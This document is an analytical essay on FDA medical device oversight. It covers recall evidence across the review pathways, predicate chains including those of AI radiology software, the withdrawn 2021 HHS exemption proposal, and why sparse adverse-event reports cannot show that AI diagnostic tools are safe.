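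A study from August 2026 gives a very different split. Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues (2026) followed 193 therapeutic devices that FDA approved through PMA from 2014 through 2023, in *Premarket Clinical Evidence Strength and Recalls of High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices*. By July 2025, 68 of the devices (35.2%) had a serious recall and 20 (10.4%) had a Class I recall. The researchers traced 71.7% of the recalls to premarket causes and only 10.6% to causes that arose after release. Craven (2026) reports these results in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls of high-risk medical devices*.

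Part of the gap probably comes from how each study sorted manufacturing problems. Process control problems made up 18.6% of the recalls in the 2026 study, more than its entire after-release group, so the study probably counted most of them as premarket. Hall counted manufacturing mistakes as after-release problems.

Design faults are easier to classify, because a reviewer can examine a design before the product is sold. They caused 28.4% of the 510(k) recalls that Maisel analyzed. Healio (2024), a medical news site, reports that they caused 31.4% of Class I recalls of heart devices, and Mooghali and colleagues attribute 37.2% of the recalls they studied to faults in design or selection. If only these faults are counted, a reviewer might have found the causes of about a third of recalls.

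Even that is an upper limit, because every device in the 2026 study had passed FDA's fullest review, and the reviewers had missed each premarket fault. The main trials behind these devices typically followed patients for a median of six to nine months, while the median time from approval to recall was 2.6 years. Careful review of a nine-month trial will not find a fault that takes two years to develop.

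These figures allow a rough estimate of what full review of the 510(k) track would achieve. About one in 131 of the 510(k) devices in Dubin and colleagues' data had a Class I recall. If review could have caught the fault in about half of those cases, as Hall's figures for 510(k) devices imply, FDA would have to put about 270 devices through PMA to prevent one such recall. That would take about 320,000 extra hours of staff time, based on mid-1990s figures. Both numbers would be higher in practice because PMA misses many faults. But a single recall can involve a very large number of products. The 113 recalls that Zuckerman and colleagues counted involved 112.6 million products, an average of about a million each.

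### Why riskier devices confuse the comparison

Recall rates alone can't show how well review prevents harm, because FDA requires PMA for devices that are dangerous when they fail. PMA devices would probably have more serious recalls than 510(k) devices even if the extra review prevented a great deal of harm, just as patients in intensive care die more often than patients on ordinary wards even though the care helps them.

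Among devices that went through the same kind of review, the inherently riskier ones were recalled more often. In the 2026 study, where all devices had PMA, 23.3% of those that support or sustain life had a Class I recall, compared with 4.5% of the others. In Maisel's data, life-sustaining devices made up 8.5% of the 510(k) clearances with a recall and 3.2% of those without one. Comparing devices within one specialty does not remove the effect of inherent risk. Among heart devices in Dubin and colleagues' study, 9.6% of those with PMA had a Class I recall, compared with 1.8% of those with 510(k) clearance, but the PMA group will include more of the devices that keep a patient's heart beating.

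FDA's grading of recalls widens the gap, because it would treat a recall for a dead battery as more serious in a pacemaker than in a powered wheelchair. This may be why the hazard ratio is much higher for Class I recalls than for recalls of any kind.

Regulators also watch riskier devices more closely. FDA can require the maker of a PMA device to keep studying it after approval, and in the 2026 study 40.0% of devices with such a requirement had a serious recall, compared with 22.6% of the rest. The studies may have uncovered faults that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, or FDA may have required them for devices it already expected to have problems. Among the recalled heart devices that Healio describes, 22 of the PMA devices and none of the 510(k) devices had to be studied after approval. Fourteen of those studies had reporting delays.

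Recall rates also depend on how much people use a device, since a fault in a device with a million users will be found sooner than the same fault in one with a thousand. Dubin and colleagues could not adjust for use, and earlier researchers had not done so either.

One result from the 2026 study does suggest that better evidence before sale is worth having. A third of the devices approved on the basis of a trial with no comparison group had a Class I recall, compared with 6.3% of those whose trial had a comparison group treated at the same time. All of these devices had PMA, so the difference between pathways cannot explain the gap. But FDA may accept a weaker trial when a device is new or treats a condition with few alternatives, and such devices may be riskier to begin with. Most of the other features examined were not significantly associated with recalls.

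### Priority, Breakthrough and De Novo devices

The recall records of FDA's several programs for speeding up promising devices raise the same difficulty. *Priority reviews for class III devices increase likelihood of recalls, study finds* (Mezher, 2020) describes research on all 230 class III devices that FDA approved from 2005 through 2015. Of the 29 that got priority review, 62.1% later had a recall, compared with 29.9% of the 201 that got standard review. The recalls also came a median of 6.5 months sooner.

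The researchers, including Rita Redberg, an editor of the journal that published the work, blamed an emphasis on speed over evidence. But priority reviews took longer, with a median of 21 months compared with 14 for standard reviews. FDA had long said that devices in these programs can take longer to review because they are more complex and raise new scientific questions. Complex, unfamiliar devices are also more likely to fail however they are reviewed. The priority group had only 29 devices, too few to separate the two explanations.

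The Breakthrough Devices Program, which has since replaced priority review, covers devices that promise more effective treatment or diagnosis of serious conditions. Their makers get more contact with FDA staff, and FDA reviews their applications ahead of others and can let them collect some of the evidence after approval. By mid-2025 the agency had authorized 160 such devices, and 17 of them had been recalled, according to Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026). One recall, of a PMA device, was Class I, and the other 16 were Class II.

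Gupte, Nitave and Gobburu (2025), in *Regulatory Landscape of Accelerated Approval Pathways for Medical Devices*, counted only 8 recalls among the 128 devices authorized by September 2024 and took this as a sign of a strong safety record. That conclusion was premature because most of the devices had been on sale for only a short time. FDA authorized one Breakthrough device in 2016 and 32 in 2024. If the later count of 17 recalled devices among 160 used comparable methods, the number doubled within a year. The recalled share is already close to what Dubin and colleagues found for 510(k) devices after 2 to 12 years on the market.

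More than half of the Breakthrough devices authorized in 2024 came through 510(k), so their makers had to show both that the device deserved special treatment and that it was substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A device can meet both requirements because it can qualify for the program without using breakthrough technology, but FDA rarely reveals which of the program's criteria it applied.

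De Novo devices look safer, at least those that treat patients. From 2011 through 2019, FDA authorized 63 moderate-risk therapeutic devices with public decision summaries through De Novo classification. Six had been recalled by March 2020. None of the recalls was Class I, and three were for shipping or labeling problems. None of the 63 devices sustained life and only ten were implants, so their record is weak evidence of how an unfamiliar device with a riskier use would perform.

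### Exempt devices

Almost nobody has studied recalls of exempt devices as a group. Zuckerman and colleagues counted 8 high-risk recalls of exempt devices in five years but gave no rate. Calculating one would also require the number of exempt devices on the market. A third study of the period, which AdvaMed paid the research institute Battelle to conduct, left exempt devices out of its statistics.

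Hall's seven recalls in the "Class I or unknown" group are the only ones in these studies with published causes. Three came from manufacturing, two from sterilization, one from a regulatory violation and one from a design fault. Hall counted six of the seven as having arisen after release, so review before sale could have prevented at most one of them. (The regulatory violation might make it two, because Hall's totals for 510(k) devices appear to treat the same cause as a premarket one.)

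On this evidence, exempt devices account for only a small share of serious recalls, and most of those recalls are like that of the contaminated tongue depressor. The first premise of the argument against AI exemptions is that light tracks contain much of the serious harm. This is true of the 510(k) track but unproven for exempt device types. However, seven recalls are very few, and a fault is counted only if someone notices it and the maker acts on it.

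Device types that FDA moved from one class to another provide more informative evidence, because the same kind of product can be compared before and after the change. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025), an economics working paper, examines types that FDA moved from class II to class I, where makers generally no longer need a 510(k). The main analysis covers 56 types that moved after 1996. It compares the change in reports of deaths, hospitalizations and life-threatening events for each type with the change over the same years in similar types that did not move. This cancels out any outside trend that affected both groups equally.

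After the move, hospitalizations were 61% to 71% lower than predicted from the comparison types, and deaths were perhaps 40% to 70% lower, though they started at only 0.2 a year per type. These figures use raw MAUDE counts, but the decline remained when Rogers divided events by the number of related medical procedures, which was possible for 15 of the types.

Less review probably didn't make devices safer by itself, and Rogers offers a legal explanation. In the 1990s, 510(k) clearance gave many makers substantial protection against lawsuits over injuries. Makers lost that protection when a device type moved to class I, so they had a stronger reason to prevent accidents. The decline was concentrated among larger firms, which have more to lose in court, since a small firm can go bankrupt and leave the injured with little.

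A later round of exemptions, in 2015, supports this account. The affected makers had no protection from lawsuits to lose, and Rogers found no detectable change in safety afterward. This result is more relevant to new exemptions where clearance no longer shields makers from lawsuits. It suggests that FDA can exempt well-chosen device types from review without a visible increase in harm, but it gives no reason to expect safety to improve.

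FDA picked types for the earlier round using a score based on their past adverse events, so Rogers's finding does not show what would happen if the agency exempted a type at random. The results were less clear for moves from class III to class II, which replaced PMA with a lighter review. Rogers found no consistent change in serious events but a possible rise in hospitalizations, and Fiedler, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, described the adverse-event results for these moves as mixed in sign and somewhat noisy.

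Moving a device type from class II to class I had better results for older technologies. Rogers estimates that the move makes reported events more severe unless the technology has been around for about 63 years. The exact age deserves little weight, because the relationship became statistically weak when Rogers measured safety by the number of serious events instead of their share of all reports. The explanation is more persuasive: makers and regulators need time to learn how a product fails and to write standards that prevent it. Rogers cautions that the estimates apply to improvements in established technologies, not to radically new ones, so they would not cover most products built on general-purpose AI models.

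## Clearance by resemblance and inherited defects

Rogers's distinction between improving an old technology and introducing a new one also matters in every 510(k) review. FDA makes this distinction by comparing the device with a predicate already in the lighter track, and lets the device in if it resembles the predicate. Exempt devices must also resemble others of their type, but no reviewer checks this before sale.

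Small differences between devices and their predicates can add up over a series of clearances. Suppose reviewers accept any surgical drill whose motor is at most 10% more powerful than its predicate's. After seven clearances, the newest drill's motor can be 95% more powerful than the original's, even though every reviewer applied the rule correctly.

Critics call this predicate creep. *Left to Their Own Devices* (Hines, Lurie and colleagues, 2010) describes an example involving a chain of only three devices. In 1995 FDA cleared the Remedi HS Drug Profiling System, which tests for illicit drugs. Ten years later it accepted that system as the predicate for the BioPlex 2200 software, which helps diagnose autoimmune disorders by matching blood test results to a patient database. In 2008 the BioPlex software became the predicate for the Pathwork Tissue of Origin Test, which compares gene activity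 in a tumor of unknown origin with the patterns of 15 common tumors.

All three products use a computer program to compare a sample with a database, but their errors have different consequences. A doctor who is wrong about where a tumor started may choose the wrong treatment. Hines and colleagues, who worked for the advocacy group Public Citizen, chose the case as an illustration, so it does not show how common such chains are. FDA also rejects some comparisons. For example, it found that a device that treats depression with magnetic fields was not substantially equivalent to electroconvulsive therapy, which induces a seizure.

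Chains can also merge. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, traced the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot cleared in 2009, through a network of 50 devices under 15 product codes. Its ancestors include products that FDA had coded as surgical gauze, an operating table and a balloon syringe. Lefkovich and Rothenberg also describe the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant that combined three features, each with a different predicate. Each feature had seemed safe on its own, and the combination went on sale without a clinical trial. The implant shed particles, and its maker had to recall it.

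Lefkovich and Rothenberg think laboratory testing usually controls the risk from small changes. But outsiders often can't check those tests. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* identifies 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each. Two predate the 1976 law, and six have no summary in FDA's database. The summaries for the other three mention bench tests but give no results.

### Two studies of recalled predicates

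Predicate creep happens when differences between devices and their predicates accumulate. Two studies in *JAMA* in January 2023 examined the opposite concern, that a new device resembles its predicate so closely that it has the same faults.

*Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart et al., 2023) used a text-extraction program to find the predicates of 35,176 devices that FDA cleared from 2003 through 2018. Of these devices, 4,007 (11.4%) had a Class I or Class II recall by the end of 2020. Devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 9.31 percentage points more likely to have such a recall than devices whose predicates had none (95% confidence interval 2.84 to 15.77).

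This large increase in risk applies to very few devices. Only 0.8% of the sample, or about 280 devices, cited predicates with that many ongoing recalls. Even if the predicates caused all of the extra risk, they would account for about 26 of the 4,007 devices with recalls.

Devices that cited more predicates also had more recalls, though the increase was small, at 1.25 percentage points for each standard deviation in the number of predicates. The University of Minnesota, where some of the researchers work, suggests that unusual combinations of devices can affect safety in unexpected ways, as happened with the ASR XL.

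Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, examined 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that had a Class I recall from 2017 through 2021. They identified the predicates of 127 of these devices, and 56 of the 127 (44.1%) had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall. In addition, 104 of the 156 had served as predicates for a total of 265 later devices, and 50 of those 104 had at least one descendant with a Class I recall.

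The 44.1% figure means little alone, because devices that were never recalled might have similar predicates. In the more informative comparison with matched controls, devices cleared on the basis of a predicate with a Class I recall had 6.4 times the risk of a Class I recall themselves (3.59 to 11.40).

Several press accounts misreported these results. Becker's Hospital Review's *2 studies note potential flaws in FDA device approvals* applied the 44.1% to all devices authorized through 510(k), but that figure covers only devices that had a Class I recall themselves. Schmitt's (2023) RAPS article, *Expert*, reported that 6.1% of the 4,007 recalled devices cited a predicate with a recall, but 6.1% is the share of all 35,176 devices that cited a predicate with an ongoing recall. MedTech Dive reported that devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 81.2% more likely to have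 a recall than the average device. The researchers compared them with devices whose predicates had no ongoing recalls and expressed the difference as a percentage of the average recall rate. This mistake makes little difference because 93.9% of devices were in that comparison group.

Herper (2023) makes a more important mistake about timing in *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk*, which describes the predicates in the second study as having previously had a Class I recall. Only about a quarter of the recalls came before FDA cleared the next device, according to Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees*. If that share applies to the 56 devices, FDA could have known about the predicate's recall in only about 14 cases.

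FDA's response was also misleading. The agency told Herper that fewer than 150 recalls in five years should be seen in the context of more than 120,000 devices that had gone through the pathway. At Schmitt's figure of roughly 3,000 clearances a year, 120,000 devices represent about 40 years of clearances, and many are probably no longer on sale.

### Faulty designs, risky types or repeat makers

A new device may be recalled because it copied a faulty design. This explanation works best for design faults, which caused about a third of recalls in the studies that examined causes. It does not cover problems such as factory contamination, which a company does not inherit by copying a rival's pump. Eric Henry, an adviser at the law firm King & Spalding, told Schmitt that a recall can also result from a change made to the predicate after its clearance, which the newer device might not share.

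Some types of device fail more often than others. An infusion pump usually has another infusion pump as its predicate, so if pumps are often recalled, recalled pumps will tend to have recalled predicates even when they inherit no fault from them. Recall rates differ considerably by type. In *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, which covers 3,194 cleared devices, implants and fixation devices had three times the recall rate of lasers and other energy devices. Matched controls correct for this only to the extent that they are the same type of device as the ones they are matched to.

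The same company may also have made both devices. The da Vinci Si and its listed ancestors had 98 recalls, all Class II, across seven devices. Intuitive Surgical made all seven. None of the ancestors from other companies had a recall, although many of those were older and simpler. A maker's later versions may share parts, a factory and a quality system with earlier ones. Such updates are common enough that *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) defines them. An AI device counts as an update if its predicate is also an AI device, from the same manufacturer and with the same product code.

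The 6.4-fold risk probably reflects some mixture of these explanations, but the study does not show how much each contributes. Researchers could estimate how often faults are inherited by comparing the reasons for each pair of recalls, because a device that inherited a fault should fail in the same way as its predicate. FDA's response should depend on the cause. Barring a predicate helps if its design is faulty, but FDA needs stricter controls on the whole device type if the type is dangerous, and it needs to inspect the maker if the maker is careless.

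FDA could use a predicate's record as a warning sign without knowing the cause. *Harmonizing Safety and Speed* (2024), since published in *Management Science*, proposes a clearance policy that combines an algorithm with human reviewers. The policy uses data including a device's similarity to its predicates and the predicates' ages and recall counts.

### Why a recalled device can still be a predicate

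US law disqualifies a device as a predicate for substantial equivalence only if FDA itself removed it from the market or a judicial officer found it to be misbranded or adulterated. FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* (2023) quotes the provision, section 513(i)(2) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A company's recall of its own product meets neither condition.

There is a reasonable case for not disqualifying every recalled device. Many recalls are corrections, and a maker that has fixed a software error may now sell a safer product than its competitors. The case is weaker when the maker has not fixed a serious design fault.

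Joseph Ross, a researcher on the second *JAMA* study, told Fierce Biotech that Congress would have to change the law to solve the problem. Edward Markey, then a member of the House, tried to change it in 2012 after recalls of transvaginal meshes that had harmed thousands of women, but the bill failed. Everhart and colleagues were more cautious and said that regulators would have to weigh several factors before changing which predicates a maker may cite.

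In 2018 FDA considered encouraging companies to use newer predicates, without a new law, by publicizing devices cleared on the basis of predicates more than ten years old. Commenters persuaded the agency that age was a poor criterion. An old implant may have a long safety record, while newer software may have better protection against cyberattacks. Everhart and colleagues also found slightly fewer recalls among devices whose newest predicate was relatively old, which casts doubt on the plan.

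The 2023 draft guidance instead recommends that makers choose a predicate that:

- FDA cleared on the basis of well-established methods;
- meets or exceeds expected safety and performance;
- has no unresolved safety problems related to its design or use;
- has had no design-related recall.

These recommendations target the faults that a new device is most likely to inherit, but they would not be binding even if finalized. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the document on an "Under Construction" list, separate from its two priority lists. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027 include final guidance on AI-enabled devices and a draft on generative AI.

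### Predicate chains of AI devices

In the first large study of AI predicates, *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) traced AI devices that FDA cleared from 2019 through 2021. They found that more than a third originated from predicates without AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed along the chain of predicates, which they considered a safety concern. At that time, only a few recalls might have involved the AI components.

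In *Beyond the Black Box*, Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024) traced the predicates of 98 radiology programs cleared by October 2023. The 67 that flag urgent scans all descended from one De Novo device, and their functions matched those of their predicates. Of the 25 that help diagnose disease, ten had a clinical function that did not match their predicate's. OsteoDetect, authorized in 2018 to find bone fractures, became the predicate for Transpara, which looks for breast cancer on mammograms. Transpara's descendants include a program for prostate cancer. In another chain, a program that examines breast ultrasounds became the predicate for one that detects coronary artery disease.

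These changes are less alarming than they sound, because a predicate only gets a program into the lighter track. The maker of a breast cancer program still has to give FDA evidence that the program performs adequately on mammograms. An exemption like the one Harrison.ai sought would remove that requirement.

The public can do little to check that evidence. Youssef and colleagues found that 56 of the 98 summaries did not explain how the maker had established the correct answers used to test the software.

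More recent devices show a similar pattern. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, identified 141 different primary predicates for AI devices cleared through 510(k) in 2024. Of these, 91 (64.5%) used AI and the other 50 did not. Only 14 were the predicate for more than one device that year.

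The predicates were also young, with a median of 2.2 years on the market. At that pace, a chain can add four or five generations in a decade. That leaves little time for problems to appear, since the median time from approval to recall in the August 2026 study was 2.6 years. Software faults may surface sooner, but many AI devices probably become predicates before anyone knows how well they work in practice.

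Chains of AI predicates may pass on weak evidence more readily than faulty designs. A company that names a competitor's program as its predicate usually has no access to the competitor's code and trains its own model. But if the first program reached the market without a trial showing that it helped patients, later ones can do the same. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, argue that gaps in evidence spread through predicate chains in this way. Of the 1,357 AI devices that FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025, they could link only 34 to registered trials and only three to studies of outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. Their search covered public records, so it would have missed unpublished tests that makers submitted to FDA.

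Predicate records can also fail to show that two companies built their products on the same general-purpose model. Those products could share a fault even if neither is the other's predicate.

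## Adverse-event counts as grounds for exemption

Predicate records show how a device reached the market, and adverse-event reports are supposed to show how it has performed since. In January 2021, HHS used these reports as its only test of which device types to exempt. It proposed to end 510(k) review for 83 class II types and one unclassified type because FDA's MAUDE database contained few or no reports about them.

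### How HHS picked 84 device types

Early in the pandemic, FDA issued 13 temporary policies that relaxed its rules for products such as gloves, ventilators and imaging systems. In May 2020 the president ordered agencies to consider which emergency waivers would help the economy if made permanent. HHS found that FDA's policies covered 221 device types. It set aside 37 that did not need 510(k) clearance, mostly because they were already exempt, and searched MAUDE for adverse-event reports under the product codes of the other 184. The search covered November 1, 2010 to November 30, 2020, and HHS separately counted reports from before and after the public health emergency began.

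| Reports in MAUDE over ten years | Device types | Types HHS chose to exempt |
|---|---|---|
| 120 or more | 74 | 0 |
| Fewer than 100, including some after the emergency began | 32 | 19 |
| Fewer than 100, none after the emergency began | 43 | 37 |
| None | 35 | 35 |
| Total | 184 | 91 |

HHS immediately exempted seven of the 91 device types, all class I medical gloves, and asked for public comment on the other 84. It read the 98 adverse-event reports for five of the glove types and found mostly tears, discoloration, debris and skin reactions, and no deaths.

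For class II types, HHS relied on the label each reporter chose: death, injury, malfunction or other. It proposed to exempt any type with fewer than 100 reports and none labeled as a death, however many were labeled as injuries. This led to the strange result that patient gowns stayed in review because their only report in ten years had the death label, while HHS proposed to exempt the product code MOS, which had 73 reports, including 52 of injuries and none of deaths.

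The 35 types with no reports included seven kinds of radiology AI for detection, diagnosis or triage:

- OEB and OMJ, programs that detect possible abnormalities on lung CT scans and chest X-rays;
- POK, programs that help diagnose lesions that may be cancer;
- QBS and QDQ, programs that combine detection with diagnosis, for fractures and for suspected cancers;
- QAS and QFM, programs that flag scans or lesions so that a radiologist looks at them sooner.

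Mammography software had one report in ten years, of a malfunction. No program of this kind marks every cancer, so the number of misses must be much higher. For some of the other codes, the ten-year search covered much less than ten years of use. FDA authorized OsteoDetect, the first fracture program, in 2018, so the search covered less than three years of MAUDE reports about that type.

### The case for the proposal

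HHS had sensible reasons to look for exemptions. It estimated that preparing and submitting a 510(k) costs between $100,000 and $4 million. If one new company entered each of the 91 markets, exemption would save $9.1 million to $364 million, though the upper figure depends on the questionable 2010 survey of device firms. HHS also calculated that a 90-day review for one new device under each of the 2,819 product codes that require a 510(k) would add up to 695 years. That total overstates the delay, because the reviews would run at the same time.

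HHS argued that review protects established companies from competitors. In support, it quoted FDA's 1975 observation that the maker of a pioneering drug may want regulators to keep treating the drug as new, because rivals then need approval too. Device and digital health companies largely opposed the exemptions, as one would expect if HHS were right, according to *HHS' proposed 510(k) exemption proves the need for regulatory science* (Craven, 2021). But radiologists buy and use the software, and three radiology groups also sent letters of opposition, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

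Some of FDA's existing rules were hard to defend. Manual stethoscopes were exempt, but electronic ones were exempt only if they monitored lung sounds. Mercury thermometers were exempt, but electronic thermometers needed clearance even if they never entered the body. FDA later moved to exempt some electronic thermometers and simple electronic stethoscopes, which suggests that HHS was right to question some of these reviews. However, HHS would also have exempted stethoscopes with algorithms.

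The pandemic waivers were a poor natural experiment, although HHS wrote that they gave it a "unique opportunity" to compare adverse events with and without the 510(k) requirement. FDA's ventilator policy, for example, let makers modify ventilators that FDA had already cleared, so the products had still gone through review. The thermometer policy let companies sell thermometers with no clearance at all, but thermometers were not among the types HHS chose. A sound comparison would be valuable because it is hard to separate the effect of review from the inherent risk of the devices in recall studies.

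The period without the requirement also lasted only about ten months. Electronic stethoscopes had two reports in the nine years before the emergency. If the waiver had no effect on that rate, the chance of no reports in the next ten months was about five in six. Hospitals postponed much routine care in 2020, and HHS had no figures on how often they used each device.

### Why HHS and FDA withdrew it

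On April 16, 2021, HHS and FDA withdrew the 84 proposed exemptions. They objected mainly that HHS had relied on MAUDE alone. A device type may have few reports because few people use it, or because users rarely report its failures. HHS had also ignored recalls, which FDA routinely considers. The law allows an exemption only if review is unnecessary to assure both safety and effectiveness, but adverse-event reports may contain almost nothing about effectiveness. An inaccurate seizure monitor or eye-pressure gauge can lead a doctor to a wrong decision without anyone filing a report.

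The agencies also criticized HHS's focus on deaths. HHS had proposed 50 of the 83 class II types for exemption solely because they had no death reports. The agencies cited one of these, code MOS, which had 52 injury reports. Injuries and malfunctions also help show whether a type needs review. Whoever files a report chooses its label, so some deaths may be listed under "Other".

The withdrawal gave several further reasons:

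- HHS had not applied the four factors that FDA uses for class II exemptions, or considered limits on any of the 84.
- The list included equipment that supports life, such as a type of home ventilator.
- The provision that HHS cited allows exemptions only for class II devices, but one type on the list, an apparatus for testing the balance system of the inner ear, was unclassified.
- The tables mismatched names, codes and legal citations. They listed one oxygenator under two different codes, both wrong, and described MOS, a code for MRI coils, as a catheter implant.
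- The agencies found no evidence that HHS had consulted FDA or even told it about the proposal, although the law directs the secretary to act through FDA's commissioner.

HHS could have fixed the last three problems by correcting the list and involving FDA, but its reliance on low adverse-event counts was harder to fix. Device lawyers already knew that FDA distrusts such evidence. Mullen (2021), in *New Administration, "Old" Rules*, notes that companies fail when they argue that FDA should clear a device because it has caused few adverse events abroad. Mullen also reports that public comments were mixed, with some support for exempting particular types such as digital pathology devices.

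Even an accurate count of zero would not have shown that the devices would be safe without review. Jochen Lennerz and colleagues, whose *Nature Medicine* commentary Craven summarizes, pointed out that the devices on the list might have been safe partly because FDA had reviewed them. If review had screened out the bad products, the remaining ones would have produced few reports, and HHS would have taken the low count as proof that review was unnecessary.

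Howard Fleishon, then chair of the American College of Radiology's board, did not expect the new administration to adopt the plan. But in the college's *Radiology Societies Urge HHS to Reject Proposed Deregulation of Specific AI Software* (2021), he urged experts to explain the plan's dangers to regulators "in case the proposal resurfaces". The proposal resurfaced in Harrison.ai's petition of October 2025.

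### What zero reports can rule out

Suppose doctors use a program 50,000 times and MAUDE contains no reports about it. If 1% of harmful events lead to a report, the chance that 300 harmful events would produce no reports is 0.99^300, or about 5%. At 95% confidence, the absence of reports is therefore compatible with up to about 300 harmful events, or 0.6% of uses.

If *n* is the number of uses and *r* is the share of harmful events that someone reports, the highest rate of harm compatible with no reports is about 3/(*n* × *r*). The 3 appears because when three reports are expected on average, the chance of receiving none is about 5%. The formula assumes that people report each event independently and that *r* is the same for all events.

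| Share of harmful events reported | Harmful events compatible with no reports | Share of 50,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 0.006% |
| 10% | 30 | 0.06% |
| 1% | 300 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 6% |

A rate of 0.6% is very high in cancer screening. In the earlier example of mammography software, 10 of every 2,000 women screened had cancer, or 250 of 50,000. A program that missed all 250 cancers would still have an 8% chance of producing no reports, so the absence of reports would not rule out, at 95% confidence, that the program was useless. Somebody would notice a program that never marked a cancer, but one that missed half of them would be harder to notice and would have a 28% chance of producing no reports.

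The 1% is an assumption, and the true share must vary a lot with the kind of failure. Surveys suggest it is often low. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey*, about 45% of health professionals had encountered an adverse event involving a device, but only about 17% had ever reported one. The results differed widely between studies. The surveys also count people rather than events, so a nurse who has seen twenty failures and reported one counts as someone who reports.

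HHS did not know the number of uses or the share of adverse events reported, so it could not have calculated an upper limit on the harm rate for any of its 35 types with no reports. If 1% of events lead to reports, ruling out a harm rate above 0.1% takes 300,000 uses without a report. New products are the least likely to have been used that many times, so a rule that exempts types with no reports favors those with the shortest history of use.

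Adverse-event counts can still be useful alongside other evidence. In the 1990s, FDA used past adverse events to choose which device types to exempt. Rogers found no rise in reported harm afterward, but had to rely on the same database to measure it. A low count is also stronger evidence of low risk for a product like a glove, because the wearer can usually see a tear.

### Why a missed diagnosis rarely produces a report

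Suppose a triage program fails to flag a scan that shows bleeding in the brain, and the scan waits three hours in the ordinary queue. The radiologist who eventually reads it sees the bleed but has little reason to ask what the software did, since it leaves most scans unflagged. If the patient dies, everyone may reasonably attribute the death to the bleed. RSNA warned FDA in February 2026 that failures of radiology AI "may be silent", appearing as missed findings, delayed diagnoses or inappropriate triage instead of an obvious malfunction.

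Someone who does notice the error may still not consider it reportable. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and malfunctions likely to cause them if they happened again. But a program that marks 90% of cancers misses one in ten even when it works as its maker described. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that estimates an 80% chance of disease in a patient who turns out to be healthy. The estimate may still be correct, because one in five patients with an 80% chance of disease will be healthy.

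Errors in a diagnostic program's probability estimates become visible only across many patients. If the program gives each of 100 people an 80% chance of having a disease and only 30 have it, its estimates are clearly wrong. MAUDE collects reports of individual events, so it is poorly suited to recording this finding. It also would not show that a program performs worse for one ethnic group or has become less accurate as a hospital's patients changed. Doctors may also stop paying attention to a program they find useless, and Babic and colleagues note that these doctors have little reason to report it.

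Hospitals can look for misses by systematically comparing the software's output with radiologists' final reports. The American College of Radiology (2025) told FDA that busy practices need automation to do this, with experts reviewing the cases where the two disagree. The comparison can't reveal a tumor that both the software and the radiologist missed. Some outputs are even harder to check, such as a measurement that would take a radiologist too long to repeat by hand, or a risk score that only years of follow-up can confirm. In November 2026 Marcus Schabacker of ECRI, a nonprofit working with FDA to track AI devices, urged buyers to decide how they will detect failures, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

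Missed diagnoses occasionally reach MAUDE. In January 2019 a patient had a negative result from a HeartFlow analysis, which looks for narrowed heart arteries. The patient later developed serious chest pain, a CT scan showed that the first result had been wrong, and doctors urgently referred the patient for cardiac catheterization. HeartFlow investigated and blamed an analyst, not the software, but still filed an injury report. The report came about because the patient had alarming symptoms, a second test contradicted the first, and the company chose to file it.

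Few AI products have produced many adverse-event reports. Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 through 2023 to AI devices, and 594 of them concerned two kinds of product, a system that identifies bacteria and a home glucose monitor. Of the seven detection, diagnosis and triage codes for which the HHS search had found no reports, the triage code QAS had two and the other six had none. An earlier study, *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device*, found 215 reports under software-only product codes from 2015 through 2019, or about one in 24,000 of the 5.1 million reports for all devices.

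Low adverse-event counts do not show whether radiology AI is safe or dangerous. There were fewer software products than physical devices, and many of the software products may work well. High counts are just as hard to interpret. Babic and colleagues suggest that the two products with the most reports may have unusually conscientious makers. If so, an exemption rule based on counts would penalize those makers and give every company a reason to report less.

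### Late, incomplete and hard-to-search reports

Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report an event after they learn of it. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined 4.4 million manufacturer reports that FDA received from September 2019 through December 2022. About 71% arrived on time, 4.5% arrived 31 to 180 days after the manufacturer learned of the event, and 9.1% arrived after more than 180 days. The late reports included 1,004 deaths.

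The remaining 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. BMJ Group's press release, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, opens by claiming that over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline, but that total includes about 685,000 with unusable dates. About 600,000 reports are known to be late, and more than half of those came from three manufacturers and 13 devices.

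Late reporting is probably a smaller problem for exemption decisions than underreporting. Among reports with usable dates, 6.9% of those about class I devices were late, compared with 22.4% for class III. A six-month delay also matters little in a ten-year count, though it matters more in a ten-month natural experiment, because an event from the autumn of 2020 could easily have reached FDA after HHS finished counting.

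Adverse-event reports about AI devices also omit more information than device reports in general. Babic and colleagues found that 32% lacked an event date, compared with 21.9% for all devices, and 30% lacked the reporter's occupation, compared with 12.7%. None gave the event's location, though 90.1% of all device reports also lack it. Location is especially useful for AI because its accuracy can differ between hospitals.

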